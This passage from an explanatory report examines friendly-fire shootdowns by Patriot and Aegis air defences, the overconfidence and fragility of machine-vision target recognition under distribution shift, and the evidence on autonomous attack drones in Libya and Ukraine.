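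People can also die when a Patriot does not fire. In 1991, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* attributes this to a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

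### Automation bias

Scharre sees the Tornado shootdown as an example of automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, because the operator accepted the computer's mistaken classification. He quotes an Army investigation that criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

The Army had taught its crews to behave this way, though the term can make it sound like a personal failing. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no IFF reply and a poor link to headquarters, so they could not easily have checked the computer's classification. Their best option was to wait, which their training discouraged.

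Even a well-trained operator finds it hard to supervise a machine that is nearly always right. Checking it takes effort and almost never turns up a mistake, so the operator's attention drifts. People who rarely control a system by hand also get worse at it, and are slower to notice a problem and take over. According to Hawley, the general who asked for his study of the shootdowns described the job as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

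Many of a system's alarms can also be false even if it rarely mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. Suppose the software makes that mistake on only 1 friendly flight in 10,000. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms. If it also detected all nine real missiles, nearly a third of its thirteen alarms would be false. An operator who knew only that the software was right about 99.99 percent of friendly flights would trust those alarms far too much.

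The error rate in this example is invented, and the real one may have been much worse. Riggs describes hundreds of false missile tracks. That complicates the explanation for the F/A-18 shootdown, because the Patriot crews had good reason to distrust their screens. His sources say the track that led to the shootdown looked more convincing than earlier false ones because several batteries appeared to confirm it.

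The Defense Science Board wanted to give operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that crews need better training, with difficult cases instead of rote drills, but doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system at all. He also warns that people who trust the system too little and insist on checking each target may be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

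After 2003, the Army began training crews to question the computer's classifications. Yet Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

Scharre nevertheless argues for keeping people involved because they can stop an error from repeating. After each shootdown in Iraq, people changed how the Patriots operated. A fully autonomous version might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This argument seems right, but it is about limiting the number of accidents, and the changes came too late to help the crew of the first aircraft shot down.

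### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them. He called these "normal accidents" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. They occur in systems that are both complex, so parts interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene.

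His standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Each fault was minor, but together they led to a partial meltdown.

Scharre and Hawley both apply this idea to the Patriot. The F/A-18 case fits it fairly well. Interference between radars combined with a new precaution and an ambiguous order, and the missile launched within seconds. The Tornado case fits less well because several of its causes were already known. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode.

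Scharre also makes a simpler argument that does not depend on complexity. With 60 batteries monitoring 41,000 sorties, there were probably millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have mistaken a friend for an enemy, so even a tiny error rate would produce some accidents. But it follows only that the error rate will not reach zero, and the Army might have gone through the war without shooting down a friendly aircraft if it had repaired its IFF.

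Critics of Perrow point to "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. Their members expect things to go wrong, study small failures and defer to whoever knows the system best, regardless of rank. Hawley's examples include air traffic control and nuclear submarines. The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The programme requires documented proof that the parts keeping water out meet their specifications, and the Navy has not lost a submarine certified under it. Hawley says Patriot units did not meet the standard of a high-reliability organisation in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

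SUBSAFE shows that a determined organisation can make a complex machine much safer. But it deals mainly with flooding, a hazard that does not adapt to defences against it. Scharre points out that armed forces also face enemies who hide information, send false signals and look for weaknesses. *Machine Failing* adds that many of the military operations studied in the high-reliability research took place outside combat, so safety competed less with other goals.

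Crews of the Navy's Aegis air defence ships are a closer comparison, since they also have to identify aircraft quickly. Aegis is more flexible than the Patriot's automatic mode because it lets a captain set in advance how much the system may do by itself against different threats. But its record is less reassuring than SUBSAFE's. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. The airliner might have been saved if the crew had trusted the computer's data more.

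In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew survived. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first word of the engagement.

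*Machine Failing* offers a third explanation. It argues that both sides of this debate concentrate on how armed forces operate a system, although many of the important safety decisions are made earlier, during its design. The *Vincennes* crew had no display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so they had to work it out from successive altitude readings during combat. An engineer with combat experience had argued for such a display in the 1970s. In the Patriot's case, too, soldiers tested the software when it was nearly finished and major changes were expensive.

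This explains the Tornado shootdown better than Perrow's theory does, because people could have fixed the broad classification criteria and unreliable IFF. It is less convincing for the F/A-18 shootdown. Involving soldiers earlier might have revealed the ghost tracks, but those appeared when many radars operated close together, which is hard to reproduce before a war.

### The South African gun accident

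On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen during an exercise at Lohatlha, South Africa. An early report, the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), described a computerised gun swinging wildly and firing hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. The defence force initially investigated whether a software fault was the cause.

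Days later, the defence minister told parliament that the burst had lasted an eighth of a second, far too short to fire hundreds of shells. The burst came immediately after technicians had repaired the gun, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Engelbrecht reports in *Software acquitted* (2008) that a military board of inquiry and a police investigation both blamed a mechanical failure in January 2008 and ruled out software and human negligence. The board traced the failure to a lever connected with the gun's hand-operated drive.

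There is an official cause, but outsiders had little chance to check it. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* shows an opposition party still demanding the report's publication under a later minister. On the available evidence, this was a mechanical accident with a powerful gun. Unlike the Patriot cases, it provides no evidence about how well a computer chooses targets.

### Time pressure without a race

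Time pressure contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to respond, and the crews in the F/A-18 case believed a missile was seconds away. This resembles the race for speed in battle that Scharre describes, in which fast weapons push armed forces to automate their responses. Because of the war, one battery also went into action before its communications equipment had arrived.

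There is no public finding that the Army skipped tests because it feared a rival would field a better system. The automatic mode did come from a Cold War programme, and congressional auditors cited in *Machine Failing* found that the Army had moved earlier versions of the Patriot into production despite major problems in tests. But *Machine Failing* blames a rigid procurement process, and Hawley blames schedules, budgets and complacency after 1991. As with the Osprey, these pressures were enough to put a flawed system into service without a race against a rival.

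## Target recognition that works in tests and fails in the field

After a Patriot shot down the British Tornado, investigators could point to an overly broad rule that engineers had written into its software. Newer weapons that use cameras to find tanks or trucks mostly rely on software that learned from examples. Engineers don't write rules for what a tank looks like, so when the software labels a tractor as a tank, there may be no faulty rule to find.

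### How software turns a picture into a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers that record the colour at each point. It multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers to produce a score for each label, such as "tank", "truck" or "bus". During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the multipliers so that the right label scores higher on pictures that engineers have labelled. The scores need not depend on the features a person would use. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stand on grass, grass may raise the score for "tank".

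*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains that the last layer turns the scores into confidences, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The usual formula raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If the scores are 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus, the confidences are about 84, 11 and 4 percent.

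A classifier's confidences measure only how far one label's score is ahead of the others, although they look like probabilities. If the only labels are tank, truck and bus, a combine harvester will come out as some mixture of them, because the three confidences have to add up to 1. Engineers can add a label for "something else", but it works well only for things that resemble the examples of it in the training pictures.

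A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions scored 0.8 are correct about 80 percent of the time. Engineers can check this on test pictures and rescale the scores if they are off. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), detectors often lose calibration when they are used in a new setting, and it is hard to restore without labelled pictures from that setting.

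Distribution shift can hide the features that software uses to label a target. From a new angle, a tank's gun may no longer stick out from its outline. Snow hides small details, and a camouflage net breaks up the edges. The label may then be wrong, and so may the software's confidence in it, because engineers calibrated that confidence on other pictures. Decoys are a slightly different problem, because software that judges by appearance is working as designed when it labels a good inflatable tank "tank".

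### The Air Force's missile recogniser

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of experimental target-recognition software. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, and was right about 25 percent of the time.

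The 90 percent figure was the software's confidence in its own answers, though the headline makes it sound like an earlier test score. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the first sensor. Military Times wrote in 2026 that the software had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test, not use in operations.

The case shows that accuracy can collapse while confidence stays high, but little else. Simpson's figure was approximate, and he did not say how many images it was based on or whether the errors were missed missiles or false alarms. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from his account which change lowered the accuracy. He also did not say how well a human analyst would have done with the second sensor.

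Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. Defense One adds that the right data can be hard to get. A company developing driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but it is harder to get pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle.

Other systems have shown the same gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to sort photographs into broad categories, then tested them on kinds of object within those categories that were absent from training. One network's accuracy fell from 91 to 61 percent, while its average confidence fell only from 93 to 82 percent. Across all the networks and datasets, accuracy on the unfamiliar kinds was between 30 and 70 percent and confidence between 64 and 90 percent.

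Su and colleagues also degraded pictures of familiar objects until accuracy had fallen as much as it had for unfamiliar ones. Confidence fell by 17 points on average for the degraded pictures, compared with 10 for the unfamiliar objects. A low confidence score may therefore give some warning of a bad picture, but less warning of a clear picture of something new. The main results come from networks trained from scratch. Using networks already trained on other pictures reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. The study used everyday photographs, but a new variant of an armoured vehicle would presumably cause the same overconfidence.

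### The Marines and the cardboard box

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme, Squad X, that was meant to warn infantry of people approaching. Phil Root, a DARPA official, described one trial to Scharre, who recounted it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a detector to provide training data. On the seventh day they played a game in which a Marine won by touching the robot that carried the detector without being detected.

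Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that eight Marines tried to evade an AI detector and it missed all of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box while giggling audibly, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

The trial measured whether a detector trained on people walking could find people who were deliberately doing something else. Root's account does not include how many ordinary walkers the detector found that day, or how many false alarms it raised. Eight misses in eight attempts are compatible with a true detection rate as high as 37 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, and counting the two Marines in one box as a single attempt would raise that limit. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and the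 technology has improved a great deal since.

An enemy can still adapt. The Marines found the weakness in about a day, without any knowledge of the software. DARPA could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next squad would have tried something else. In all of the reported failures, the system missed a person, so the trial is evidence that soldiers might get past such a detector, but not of how often a weapon using it would attack a civilian.

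### Recent tests on military vehicles

Researchers have since tested machine vision on military vehicles more carefully, and much of the published work comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered parts of pictures of 18 kinds of vehicle with grey marks. Fine marks imitating rain reduced accuracy more than solid bars, which left whole sections of the vehicle visible. With about 80 percent of the picture covered, one model's accuracy fell by 60 percentage points under the rain marks and 22 under the bars.

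They also retrained the final layer of another model on military pictures. Its accuracy on clean pictures rose from 56 to 88 percent, but the share of that accuracy it kept in simulated snow fell from 54 to 36 percent, averaged over all amounts of snow. Multiplying each accuracy by the share kept gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 percent before the retraining and 32 percent after it. A test on clean pictures alone would have missed that the model barely improved in snow.

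Camouflage also makes detectors much less accurate. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles. Its mean average precision fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. This score runs from 0 to 100 and combines correct labels with correct locations, so it is not the percentage of vehicles identified. Most of the pictures were close-ups in which the vehicle was still plainly visible, and the detector's main difficulty was telling one armoured vehicle from another.

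Stein and colleagues then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. This raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9 without reducing it on uncamouflaged vehicles, so engineers can recover part of the loss, at least when they know what camouflage to expect. The generator imitated branches and nets well, but not multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that is rare in ordinary picture collections. Training on these poor imitations did not improve recognition of vehicles under the real covering. The results improved after the researchers adjusted the generator with 14 real examples, but an armed force may not have that many pictures of a covering that its enemy has kept in storage.

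Performance can also vary widely within a single war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose classifier on 289 vehicle images cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It correctly labelled 81 percent of the images from the first video, 45 percent from the second and 88 percent from the third. They attribute the difference to video quality. The classifier had no special training for the task, so a purpose-built one might do better. An average over the three videos would have hidden the poor result on the second.

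A related problem is that a classifier's training data may include the public test images. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, avoided this by using unpublished footage from military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify the type of vehicle. The best reached an average precision of nearly 30 percent. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved results on aerial footage but worsened them on ground footage. The models were fairly small and mostly designed to run in real time, and none had been trained on military data. The researchers conclude that training on military data is still crucial, which supports collecting more of it rather than abandoning the technology.

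Civilian studies have found similar problems. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) compared four kinds of network on about 85,000 vehicle pictures from Brazil and found that a change of setting mattered more than the choice of network. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of work on self-driving cars, concludes that a change in conditions hurts detectors mainly by making them miss objects. It also notes that engineers can correct a detector's confidence in fog while its accuracy still falls. The balance between misses and false alarms that engineers choose in clear weather may not hold in fog.

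### Pictures altered to mislead

Someone can also alter a picture, or the object in it, to make a classifier mislabel the object. A classifier may depend on patterns that people do not notice, so changing those patterns can change the label while a person sees the same vehicle as before. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, lists such alterations alongside electronic jamming among the things a recogniser has to withstand. The kind of model that van Woerden and colleagues tested is also known to be vulnerable to these alterations.

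Doing this is harder on a battlefield than in a laboratory, because the change has to keep working as the drone's distance and angle vary, and the enemy may not know which software the drone uses. But the enemy may learn this from a captured drone, and the Marines avoided detection using only a cardboard box.

### Why most alarms can be false

As with the Patriot, software with low error rates can still raise many false alarms, and when targets are rare, nearly all of its alarms may be false. Suppose a drone searches an area containing 100 tanks and 99,900 other objects. If its software flags 90 percent of the tanks and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other objects, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

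| | Flagged as a tank | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **100 tanks** | 90 | 10 |
| **99,900 other objects** | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The software raises 5,085 alarms, and only 90 of them (1.8 percent) are correct, even though it classifies 95 percent of all the objects correctly. Software that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9 percent of the objects correctly but find no tanks.

A laboratory test can easily hide this. If the test set has 100 tanks and 100 other objects, the same software raises 90 true alarms and 5 false ones, so about 95 percent of its alarms are right. Engineers could calibrate its confidence perfectly on that set, and it would still be far too high in the field because tanks are rarer there, even if every tank looked exactly like those in the test.

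A commander can increase the share of alarms that are correct by choosing where to search. In an area with 100 tanks among 1,000 objects, the software would raise 90 true and 45 false alarms, so two thirds would be correct. The same recogniser could be useful against an armoured column in open country and disastrous over a city. The harm also depends on what happens after an alarm. In a decision-support system, the earlier 4,995 false alarms would waste analysts' time if the analysts caught them, whereas an autonomous weapon without a further check would attack the objects that triggered them.

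A second recogniser with the same error rates would help greatly if its errors were independent. Requiring both to agree would leave 81 true alarms and about 250 false ones, so nearly a quarter of the alarms would be right. But different models tend to fail on the same things. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by general-purpose AI models on visual puzzles. On puzzles that at least five models failed, typically 80 percent of the failing models went wrong for the same reason. Misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role accounted for 20 percent of all failures. If two military recognisers share errors in this way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. This may also have been true of the Patriot batteries that reported the same missile.

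### What the newest general-purpose models can see

The largest AI models now process both pictures and text, and they are much more capable than the detectors in most military studies. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but the average fell to 86 percent when models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

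The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. The five best models could solve every group of related questions when they had several tries, so their problem was inconsistency. That matters to an armed force because a weapon may get only one try.

Other results vary greatly with the task. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), published in July, three people averaged 96 percent on puzzles such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 11 percent. By November, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was outscoring people on questions about distances in *FlowBench* (2026), by 86 to 71 percent on one type of question. *HumanSightBench* (2026) ranks the same model first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but behind a Chinese model in perceiving colour.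 A model's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do a particular visual task, such as finding tanks.

A small attack drone may not be able to carry the computer that a large model needs, and jamming can cut the drone's link to a data centre. These models are easier to use in decision-support systems, where people can check their output.

### Comparing machines with people

People misidentify targets too, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did in 1988. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that a US strike in Somalia killed up to 22 members of friendly forces in September 2016. Software with a substantial error rate could still be an improvement if the people it replaces do worse.

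Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian deaths rose after its introduction. This weakens the claim that AI made strikes safer there, but does not show that the software identified targets worse than people had. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that policy changes also contributed to the rise. A government that orders more strikes may kill more civilians even if each strike is more accurate.

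A fair comparison would start by giving people and software the same pictures. *FlowBench* did not fully do this, because its people and models answered different subsets of the questions. *Front-to-Back* (2026) did better by having both match the same vehicles seen from the front and from behind. It also found that showing the whole scene, instead of just the vehicle, helped people slightly and made nearly every model less accurate. A test with tightly cropped pictures would therefore overstate how well the software performs compared with a soldier in the field, who can see the road and buildings around a vehicle.

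The people in the test should be trained soldiers, working with as little time and sleep as they would have in combat. The pictures should show the weather and camouflage found where the weapon will operate, with targets as rare as they are there. Testers should count missed targets and false alarms separately, and let an opponent try to fool both the people and the weapon. They should also record whether errors occur one at a time or all at once.

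The realistic alternative to a person working alone is often a person using software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven's image recognition marks possible targets in video for people to validate. Automation bias can weaken that check, so testers have to measure how well the person and the software perform together.

Even a perfect recogniser would give a commander only part of the information needed to decide whether to attack. During a US raid in Syria in 2019, Maven's software detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends, according to reporting that Bureau of AI summarises. A ground commander then called in an attack that killed the friends, and the farm worker lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection was no evidence that the men inside were fighters.

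## Attack drones in Libya and Ukraine

Recognition errors that are harmless in a laboratory can hurt people when similar software steers a drone carrying a warhead. Drones have reportedly picked out and attacked people by themselves in both Libya and Ukraine. The evidence from Libya is thin. There is much more from Ukraine, but most of it concerns drones that pursue a target a pilot has already chosen.

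### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. A pilot can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government used Turkish weapons in an offensive against the troops of Khalifa Haftar, who had attacked Tripoli. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Rešlová) reproduces the passage and an article about it from The Verge.

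Several news outlets reported that robots might have hunted people autonomously for the first time, but the panel had not established this. It did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that one had attacked without a link to its pilot. Because the panel wrote "or", it is also unclear whether Kargu-2s or larger, remotely piloted aircraft hit the convoys. The Verge took the panel's "significant casualties" to be among Haftar's forces in general, but in the original text the phrase refers to their Pantsir air defence systems.

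Specialists disagreed about the passage. Kallenborn, an analyst quoted by The Verge, thought it heavily implied that machine learning had played a part. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had been. He added that casualties were hard to attribute to any one weapon because howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, but its marketing had described on-board machine learning that could respond to vehicles and people. Neither statement is strong evidence, because a manufacturer has reason to exaggerate a drone's capabilities in a brochure and to play them down after a UN report.

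The word "first" is doubtful too, since the Harpy could select its own targets decades earlier. The Kargu-2's new feature would be its ability to pick out a person from a camera image. Kallenborn noted that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether it is operating autonomously or under manual control, so even an eyewitness could not have determined which mode it was in.

### How jamming led to autonomy

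Ukrainian companies turned to autonomy largely because jamming can cut the radio link between a pilot and a drone. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show the view from its camera, and steers it by radio until it hits something. A jammer fills the control and video frequencies with noise. Russian forces put jammers near valuable targets such as command bunkers and artillery, so pilots often lose contact with the drone just before it arrives. *In Ukraine, a New Arsenal of Killer A.I. Drones Is Being Born* (Chivers, 2025) describes two solutions, which are to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable or to let software finish the attack.

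The Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, steers a drone to a target chosen by its pilot. The pilot flies close to the target, places a cursor over it and approves the attack. The software then tracks that part of the picture as the drone moves and steers towards it without any radio signal. In principle, it can do this without distinguishing a tank from a tractor. Chivers watched an unarmed drone chase a car this way for half an hour, and the driver could not get away. But the car was alone in open country, in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way.

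A drone can also lose its link to the operator without enemy interference. The Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone from a company led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Steep dives sometimes break the connection, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone analyst and former operator quoted in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. A drone that has locked on to its target can still finish the dive.

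Software can also help find the target. Schmidt's Bumblebee quadcopter draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles in the video, often before the pilot has noticed them, and the pilot picks one. If jamming cuts the link before the drone reaches the area, the pilot can't pick a target, so makers have a reason to let the drone search and choose by itself.

### Which step makes a drone autonomous

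A drone is autonomous if its software selects the target, whether or not the link to its pilot is working. For example, a drone that patrols a road and attacks whichever truck it recognises is autonomous. An Underdog drone that has lost the link to its pilot is still semi-autonomous, because the pilot chose its target. Using a stored map to reach fixed coordinates does not make a drone autonomous either.

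X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, trains long-range drones to recognise objects such as oil tanks. Such a drone is semi-autonomous if planners have chosen a particular oil tank and the software only corrects a small navigation error, but autonomous if it attacks the first oil tank it detects in a port. X-Drone's founder told Chivers that the company also has quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without a human involved. A pilot can cancel an attack, but if communications fail, the drones could find and attack targets on their own. Chivers could not establish whether this had happened.

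### Numbers and hit rates

The most widely quoted comparison of FPV drones with and without autonomous guidance comes from a 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites the report's hit rates, which are 10 to 20 percent without autonomous guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. At those rates, each hit takes an average of five to ten drones without guidance and fewer than two with it.

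Soldiers who work with these weapons are less enthusiastic. A captain in the Khartia Brigade, one of Ukraine's most technically advanced units, and other technicians told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts can be right, because a skilled pilot with a clear video feed may beat the software, but many pilots have neither. The CSIS figures do not come from a trial that tested both kinds of drone against the same targets. A hit also shows only that the drone reached the object it was following, which may have been the wrong one.

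Most of the other figures come from people with an interest in the product:

| System | What its software does | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog | Chases a target the pilot has chosen | More than 50,000 modules delivered by the end of 2025 | Chivers, apparently from the company |
| X-Drone software | Navigates, recognises and attacks targets | More than 30,000 weapons by late 2025 | The company's founder |
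| Bumblebee | Highlights targets and chases the chosen one | More than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025; over 70 percent direct hits | The maker's pamphlet |
| Hornet | Does the same at ranges above 90 miles | Planned output of over 6,000 a month | The maker's pamphlet |
| Merops | Intercepts Russia's long-range Shahed drones | Hit rate of up to 95 percent | Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister |
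| All AI-enhanced drones | Various | 10,000 bought in 2024, when Ukraine made about 2 million drones | CSIS |

Russia's numbers are harder to find. Ukrainian officials have reported small Nvidia computers in two Russian drones, the V2U and the MS001, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. United24 Media reports that an upgraded Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed, also carries one. These computers can recognise targets, but they can also be used only for navigation, by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, so finding one does not show how the drone chose its target.

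### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced attack drone, dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software had then picked a target there, probably the propane tanks.

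Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the experts' evidence, which The New York Times first reported. The drone was flying with about five others, and none of them was transmitting. The wreckage of the Molniyas contained cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The lack of a radio link alone proves little, since a drone can follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates. Stronger evidence came from an unencrypted Nvidia computer, which held terrain images, along with code that the experts said showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

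This evidence is much stronger than anything known about the Kargu-2, but it all comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other Molniyas, but not of the one that killed three people. Bondar said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed. The drone was probably able to choose a target by itself, but it is less certain that it did so in its last seconds, because it hit a wall.

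A lawyer could call the drone semi-autonomous if the operators chose the petrol station and the software chose only which part of it to hit. If the investigators are right, the operators meant to attack the station, so the drone's unreliability was not the only cause of the deaths. A drone that worked perfectly might have set off the propane and killed more people.

### How common full autonomy is

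Ukraine has reportedly let drones choose human targets as well. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said in 2026 that ten drones in a "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar two years earlier. He is the only source, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that with these drones "you cannot see the video, nothing". If so, someone must have watched from elsewhere to know whom the drones had killed.

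Fedorov became defence minister in 2026 and lost the job that summer. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports his account of a later weapon, a drone that chooses its own targets without a radio link. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported deaths from those strikes.

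Zhluktenko said the same month that all systems on the battlefield still largely kept a human in the loop. The main evidence against his claim concerns Russian drones. Three days before the petrol station strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert known as Flash, reported that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia (Kostenko, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). Ukrainian officials told The New York Times that Russia had been testing them there since May. The drones came in waves, which is consistent with either testing or mass use, and nobody has published a count.

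Loose wording makes it harder to tell how autonomous these drones are. Axe (2026), in *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone*, writes that Hornets "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks as far as 100 miles behind the front. Zhluktenko, however, describes Hornets whose operators choose the target and let the drone finish the attack. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, which may mean only that it keeps going after the link drops. Whether the operator or the drone chooses the target matters a great deal on a road that civilians also use, because software that recognises trucks cannot determine whose they are.

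Guidance in the last stretch of flight is now routine. The Ukrainian defence ministry says that AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during about the first nine months of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Without a starting number, it is impossible to tell what share of all strikes were AI-guided. At the end of 2025, Chivers found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most of the wounds. Attacks in which the software chooses the target seem to be trials or early use, though Russia may already have gone further around Zaporizhzhia.

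### Testing at the front

Ukrainian units test many of these weapons in attacks on Russian positions. Bumblebee's combat trials began in the winter of 2024–25. A pilot near Kupiansk told Chivers that his team gave it harder and harder tasks while the maker's engineers stood by to help. Developers studied combat flight logs and released new software, which crews downloaded at the front. The drone stopped a moving truck in January, and in April a pair of Bumblebees immobilised an armoured vehicle with a jammer and a covering of anti-drone protection. Early versions needed a professional pilot, but Khartia's chief technical consultant says a beginner can now fly one.

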